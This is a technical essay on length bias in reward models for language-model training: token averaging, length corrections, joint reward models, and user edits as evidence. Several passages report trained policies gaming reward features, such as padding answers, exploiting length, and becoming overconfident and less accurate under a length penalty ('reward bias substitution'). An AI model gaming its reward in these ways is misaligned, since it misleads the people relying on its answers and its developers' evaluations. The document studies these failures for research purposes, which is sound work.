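Averaging token scores instead of summing them can penalise useful detail. Suppose a 100-token answer scores 20 points in total, and a longer version that spends another 100 tokens on a useful warning scores 30. The longer version's total is 10 points higher, but its average is lower, at 0.15 points per token against 0.20, because the added tokens average only 0.10. Summing rewards any extra token with a positive score, while averaging rewards one only if it scores above the average of the others.

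Averaging also changes the scale of the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 10-point lead gives the longer answer a better than 99.99% chance of winning, while a 0.05-point lead gives the shorter answer a 51% chance. SimPO therefore needs a scaling constant. Multiplying the averages by 20, for example, turns the 0.05-point lead into a one-point lead and raises the shorter answer's chance to 73%.

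Averaging log-probabilities, which are never positive, over an answer's tokens can favour the longer answer instead. Suppose a 100-token answer has a total log-probability of −100 and a 200-token answer has −120, because its second half is highly predictable. The shorter answer has the higher total, but the longer one has the higher average, at −0.6 per token against −1.0. Length normalisation can therefore reward padding if the padding is predictable enough.

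In a joint reward model, the effect of averaging token rewards depends on which term uses the average. A constant c in every token's reward adds c × length to a summed score but only c to an averaged one. Both terms compare one answer with another, so c cancels in any term that uses the average, and that term can't change c.

The table assumes that demonstrations are shorter than the policy's answers, that raters tend to choose longer answers, and that the policy is trained on the summed reward unless both terms use the average.

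| Where the reward is averaged | Effect of demonstrations on c | Effect of comparisons on c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | Lower it | Raise it | A compromise that depends on w |
| Demonstration term only | None | Raise it | c reflects only the raters' choices |
| Comparison term only | Lower it | None | c falls until the policy matches the demonstrations' length |
| Both terms | None | None | c no longer affects which answer scores higher |

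If only one term is averaged over tokens, the other source effectively determines c. If both are averaged, the sources no longer conflict over c, but long answers can still score higher if they contain more of the tokens that raters like, such as worked examples. Averaging also shrinks a term's gradients, by a factor of about 100 for 100-token answers, so a developer who averages only one term has to choose the demonstration weight w again.

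Dividing each demonstration's log-probability by its length during fine-tuning would make the policy favor short answers more than the demonstrations do. Suppose half the demonstrations for a prompt use a 100-token answer and half use a 200-token one. Ordinary fine-tuning reproduces the even split. Dividing by length gives each short demonstration twice the weight of a long one, so the policy learns to write the short answer two-thirds of the time.

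### When the longer answer deserved to win

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured what reward models lose when they stop using length. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the WebGPT comparisons and split the test pairs by whether raters had favoured the longer answer. They then trained a policy on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

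| Reward model | Accuracy | Reward-length correlation | Errors where raters favoured the longer answer | Errors on other pairs | Policy's mean answer length | Policy's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

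Balancing and ODIN both removed the correlation with length, but they more than doubled the error rate on pairs where raters favoured the longer answer. Much of that increase was unavoidable, because the ordinary model was right about these pairs largely by tending to pick the longer answer, which also made it wrong about most pairs where raters favoured the shorter one. A model that ignores length and is right 58% of the time should be wrong about roughly 42% of the pairs in each group, and ODIN comes close to that.

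The 3 to 4 point fall in overall accuracy is a better measure of what is lost, but it depends on the test set. Raters preferred the longer answer in more than half of the WebGPT comparisons, so a reward model that stops using length loses an easy way to predict their choices. On Cai and colleagues' length-balanced test set, ODIN was more accurate than the ordinary reward model in five of six cases. Neither test shows whether raters were right to prefer longer answers.

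The adaptive method in the last row is Bu and colleagues' own. It keeps the length head and adds a third head, p, which looks only at the prompt and decides how much length should count:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + p(x) · l(x, y)

Length can then earn more reward when a prompt asks for a beginner's explanation than when it asks a narrow factual question. This reward model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, and its policy wrote shorter answers that won more comparisons than they lost. But because p depends only on the prompt, 50 words of repetition earn the same credit as 50 words of useful explanation. In preliminary experiments, Bu and colleagues also found that policies exploited length with some models and datasets but not others.

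### When the policy changes in another way

Lamparth and colleagues would not have found the overconfidence described earlier if they had measured only length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table shows the average of four runs at each penalty level.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
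|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the heavier penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions widened from 24 to 43 points. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success.

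Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases like this, where a correction weakens one misleading feature of the reward and training then exploits another. The reduced hedging suggested earlier could explain the higher confidence, but it explains the fall in accuracy less well, and that fall accounted for about four-fifths of the wider gap. The researchers did not test whether the policy was relying more on confidence to earn reward or had started refusing more questions.

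The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. TriviaQA accuracy varied widely across the four runs at the heavier penalty, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%, and the changes at the lighter penalty could be chance. The result shows that a length penalty can do serious damage, but doesn't establish that this is usual. Kim, Cai and Liu and their colleagues trained policies on corrected rewards, and these mostly kept or improved their judged quality. However, a judge that rates whole answers could miss a loss of factual accuracy, so those results don't rule out a similar problem.

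### Why a fixed test set can miss the change

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot determine from such a test whether the correction will help, even if they know the true quality of every answer in the set. The effect depends on how length relates to other features in the answers of the policy being trained.

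A simplified version of the proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward is their sum, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length from it. If the features follow a normal distribution in the reference policy's answers, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. (Covariance is positive when two features tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.) Removing length from the reward therefore lowers average quality if quality's covariance with length is positive and raises it if the covariance is negative, by the size of that covariance divided by β. The same holds for confidence. In the table, β is 1 and each feature has a variance of 1.

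| Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. Average length also falls by the same amount, and only the reference policy differs. If its longer answers are usually padded, removing the reward for length improves quality, but if they are usually more detailed, quality falls.

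Developers who take their test answers from the reference policy can partly get around this by reweighting those answers by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

### Testing a published correction again

Lamparth and colleagues found a practical example of this problem in the calibration method of Huang and colleagues. They applied the method to five reward models and had each one choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model choosing an answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlations often got stronger.

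| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval: before, after | Win rate against uncorrected choices | Same-prompt correlation, GSM8K: before, after | GSM8K accuracy: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.17, 0.05 | 50.4% | 0.30, 0.02 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06, −0.10 | 48.7% | 0.03, 0.15 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13, −0.07 | 50.1% | 0.02, 0.11 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
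| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07, −0.14 | 48.2% | −0.01, 0.13 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09, −0.23 | 51.2% | −0.02, 0.07 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

The calibration worked well for the old DeBERTa model, which had strongly preferred longer answers. Afterwards, the four newer models all favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones on GSM8K, and in seven of these eight cases the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. This is probably because the fitted curve mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. Hard maths problems, for example, tend to have longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve slopes down, and subtracting it rewards length even among solutions to the same problem.

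Most effects on quality were small, and the largest was a 3.6-point fall in GSM8K accuracy for the AllenAI model. Lamparth and colleagues used one setting of the calibration for every reward model, and tuning it might have helped. Fein and colleagues' proposed correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the model's internal representation, did better in the same test. It brought the same-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them.

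### Checking a correction properly

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published studies of corrections to reward models and related methods. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, counting the two corrections the team had re-tested itself. Another 12 reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution, and the other 13 did not measure the policy's quality at all. None measured how confident the trained policy's answers were. The corrections may have worked, but the published evidence can't distinguish those that worked without side effects from those with hidden ones.

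They mainly recommend training a policy with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to choose among a policy's answers, and comparing the results with those from the uncorrected reward. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, and should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting policies. They should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, because halving every score keeps the rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty. These checks can still miss changes in features that nobody measured.

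If quality falls, Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction. If a half-strength correction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If every strength makes the answers worse, the correction is probably removing detail that readers needed.

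## Can a joint reward model separate writing habits from what readers value?

A joint reward model can have separate terms for writers' habits and raters' tendency to favor longer responses, but demonstrations and comparisons alone can't show how large those terms should be. Developers need at least one more kind of measurement, and every candidate relies on its own assumptions. The most studied candidate is people's edits to AI drafts, which make text longer in some settings and shorter in others.

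### A length term for each source

A developer could assume that demonstrators and raters value detail equally but that each group has its own bias, whereas Li and colleagues fit a single reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. Let a be the value of the detail that usually comes with 100 extra tokens. Let b_D be the demonstrators' bias from the effort or habit of writing, which is negative if they stop early, and let b_P be the raters' bias towards length itself. The length coefficient is then a + b_D in the demonstrations and a + b_P in the comparisons.

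The developer fits all three terms, discards b_D and b_P, and trains the policy on a. The demonstration gradient must also change to compare the demonstrations with answers from a simulated writer (the best policy for a + b_D). Comparing them with the policy's own answers would teach the policy the writers' habits again.

### Noise and bias

Robotics researchers already give each kind of feedback its own model of human choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, they are all the answers the writer could have given. The probability of choosing option c is

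P(c) = exp(κ · r(c)) / Σ exp(κ · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options and κ, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At κ = 0 the choice is random. Each kind of feedback has its own κ and its own options, but they all share one reward r. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to ratings and corrections.

This model treats human error as noise. A less rational person (one with a lower κ) chooses more randomly, but the best option is still the most likely choice. If the true length coefficient is a, demonstrations reflect a coefficient of κ_D · a and comparisons reflect κ_P · a. Neither κ can be negative, so these coefficients can't have opposite signs, and separate values of κ can't explain a conflict over length. If length were the only feature, the best fit to opposing data would set one κ to zero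 and ignore the data from that source.

The set of options is a better explanation. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes which options a demonstrator considered, so the model may assume the wrong ones. Someone with two minutes to answer the wine stain question may never consider writing 150 words. A model that includes the 150-word answer among the options will treat the 40-word demonstration as evidence that the writer rejected the longer answer. The term b_D acts like a gradual time limit, making each extra 100 tokens less likely regardless of their value.

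*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses demonstrations to form a robot's initial belief about the reward, then refines it with comparisons. The paper acknowledges that habits can make demonstrations differ from what people want, citing research in which people preferred autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. But its standard model of demonstrations also treats any such difference as random noise. With enough comparisons, the initial belief stops mattering and the length coefficient approaches the raters' value, which the model treats as unbiased.

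Developers could instead measure human error on tasks where they know the right answer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked for feedback on tasks with a known reward and used it to estimate κ for each kind of feedback. In simulated navigation tasks, estimating κ from 20 pieces of calibration feedback gave results close to those from using the true κ. Overestimating κ did more harm than underestimating it. Fitting κ helped even when people had systematic biases, but a lower κ makes the model trust biased feedback less without correcting the direction of the bias.

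### Why more of the same data doesn't help

In the earlier worked example, the length coefficient was −0.5 when estimated from demonstrations alone and 0.405 when estimated from comparisons alone. That gives two equations, a + b_D = −0.5 and a + b_P = 0.405, with three unknowns. Any value of a satisfies both equations for some b_D and b_P. The table shows four possible solutions and, for each, the response length of a policy trained on a alone.

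| Assumption | a | b_D | b_P | Policy's mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers have no bias | −0.50 | 0 | 0.905 | 150 |
| Both biases are equally large | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 195 |
| The extra detail is worth nothing | 0 | −0.50 | 0.405 | 200 |
| Raters have no bias | 0.405 | −0.905 | 0 | 241 |

All four rows predict the same demonstrations and the same comparisons, so even a million more of either would only make the estimate of −0.5 or 0.405 more precise and wouldn't help distinguish the rows. Simpler methods implicitly assume one of the rows. Training on comparisons alone assumes the last, and ODIN, which discards its length head, comes close to assuming the third.

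Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this result. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So a writer who stops at 40 words may want short answers and write them well, or want long answers and always give up early.

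Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the true one, but with the opposite preferences. A developer who looks for the smallest biases in the length example has a similar problem. Minimising the sum of their squares gives the second row, but minimising the sum of their absolute values leaves every a from −0.5 to 0.405 tied. The result depends on the form of the penalty, so the developer still needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

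### Adding padded pairs

One way to measure b_P is to show raters pairs in which the longer answer has 100 extra tokens but no extra content. The value of detail then drops out. Suppose the padded answer wins 52% of the time:

b_P = ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08

a ≈ 0.405 − 0.08 = 0.325

b_D ≈ −0.5 − 0.325 = −0.825

A policy trained only on *a* would average about 232 tokens, close to the length implied by the raters' choices and far from the demonstrations' 150 tokens. With 1,000 padded pairs, the 95% interval around 52% is about 49% to 55%, which corresponds to policy lengths between 220 and 245 tokens.

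This calculation fails if readers dislike padding. Suppose reading 100 tokens lowers an answer's value to them by 0.2 points. A 52% win rate then means that the raters' bias towards length is 0.28, because the loss from reading time hides 0.2 of it. The detail is still worth 0.325, but only 0.125 after subtracting that loss, so the policy should average about 212 tokens. The problem could be severe, because people in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the lengthened answer only 33.7% of the time. In this example, the same result would give a b_P of −0.68 and an a of 1.08, and the raters' dislike of padding would lead the policy to write more, at 308 tokens.

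Length may also sway raters less in padded pairs than in ordinary ones. A rater can see that an answer repeats itself, but may judge by length when two answers make different claims that are hard to check. An estimate of b_P from the padded pairs would then be too low.

A single value of a also averages over differences between prompts. Suppose a is 1 for requests to explain something and −0.35 for quick factual questions, and both are equally common. The average is 0.325, so the policy writes about 232 tokens for each, when it should write 300 for explanations and 165 for factual questions. Developers could estimate a separately for each kind of prompt, but they would need enough padded pairs for each.

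Finally, the reference policy may already have the writers' habits, and discarding b_D from the reward can't remove them. If developers have fine-tuned the policy on the demonstrations, its responses average 150 tokens, and a reward of 0.325 per 100 tokens raises that average only to a little over 180.

### Letting writers revise

Measuring b_D would provide a check on the padded pairs. Developers could show demonstrators a longer answer after they have written their own and let them copy anything useful from it, so that adding a sentence takes almost no effort. If the average demonstration grew from 150 tokens to 220, and revision removed the whole bias, a would be 0.2 and b_P about 0.205. Padded answers should then win 55% of the time. With several thousand padded pairs, a developer could tell 55% from 52%, and a mismatch would show that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

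The closest real case is the San Diego trial, in which AI drafts lengthened doctors' replies. But those doctors saw the draft before writing, and a draft can influence what people think a good reply looks like. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. The edited texts were still closer in style to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, yet participants considered the two equally representative of their own style. If length works the same way, demonstrators may keep sentences they would not have missed if the draft had left them out.

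Randomly varying the length of the draft would help separate the draft's influence from the editor's own target length. Suppose editors who receive a 100-word draft finish with 150 words on average, while those who receive a 300-word draft finish with 250. Each group has moved halfway to a target of 200 words. This estimate holds only if editors add words as readily as they cut them.

### What edits reveal about length

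Ordinary edits are attractive evidence because people make them for their own purposes. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note that an edit can serve as a demonstration (the final text), a comparison (the final text beats the draft) or a penalty (the amount of change). They derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that whether people edit one answer into another, or the reverse, depends only on how likely each answer is under the best policy.

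That assumption fails when cutting is easier than adding. Suppose a longer answer is 0.325 points better than a shorter one, and the reference policy writes both equally often. The assumption implies that people turn the short answer into the long one 1.38 times as often as the reverse. If effort prevents half of the additions and none of the cuts, the ratio falls to 0.69, and the edits appear to favour brevity.

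In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators write feedback on AI answers and paid others to edit the answers accordingly. Some editors ignored the feedback and followed their own opinions. For 3,274 answers, the dataset contains both an edit that ignored the feedback and one that followed it. The edits that ignored the feedback shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while those that followed it lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that the editors had an incentive to shorten answers because deleting is easier than writing.

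When editors followed feedback, the change in length depended on the task. On average, answers to general questions grew by only 2%, from 1,715 to 1,749 characters, and answers in languages other than English shrank by 8%. Coding answers grew by 35%, probably because editors added comments and handled more cases. Even where the average change was small, individual answers often grew or shrank a lot. On general questions, the standard deviation of the change was 758 characters, so a single correction for length would have suited few of these answers.

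Editing also lengthens medical notes in some studies and shortens them in others. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors edited 248 AI-drafted notes of consultations. The median length rose from 168 words to 203, and the doctors added eight words for every one they deleted. But *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* cites an earlier analysis by the same team in which final notes were modestly shorter than the drafts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, counted 556 insertions and 393 deletions in 200 notes. These counts of edits don't show whether the notes became longer, but condensing the draft was one of the common patterns.

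Much of this editing is unrelated to how long readers want a note to be. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in more than 45% of edited notes from one commercial product, doctors had added information that the model never received. For example, adding a blood result that arrived after the consultation makes the note longer, but the model could not have included it. Training a model on such edits can teach it to invent results.

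Jeong and colleagues therefore split each revision into single edits and sort them by purpose. The edits useful for estimating a either restore information the model had but left out or condense the text. They remove edits that rely on outside information or reflect one doctor's style, then train on the rest. This kept much of the improvement from training on all the edits while largely avoiding the invented content. They tested this on hospital summaries with simulated edits and did not try to estimate a preference for length.

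Personal habits are a problem for edits as well as demonstrations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. An untouched note may be the right length, or the physician may edit very little. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of it. A dataset of edits needs its own bias term, b_E, so it adds an unknown as well as an equation.

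### Asking people what length they want

Direct ratings of length, such as those from the weight-loss surgery patients, avoid some of these difficulties because they give a target without requiring anyone to estimate b_D or b_P. But readers can judge only what they see, so developers could show them a list of the points an answer omits before asking for the rating.

Users sometimes state the length they want in the prompt, which is good evidence of their own needs. Response-conditioned training can teach a reward model to favor responses that meet the request. However, people who state a limit may differ from those who don't, and they choose it before they know what the answer could contain. Few users would have meant to give up the safety warnings that went missing in Cahyono's experiment.

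Developers could collect stated preferences from many more people by letting users choose a verbosity setting, like those OpenAI used in its HealthBench tests. Most users might keep the default, so its popularity would be weak evidence of the ideal length. Randomly assigning the default would be more informative. If users who start with long answers switch to shorter ones more often than users who start with short answers switch to longer ones, the long default is probably too long for many of them. This is a fairer test than editing because switching takes the same effort in either direction.
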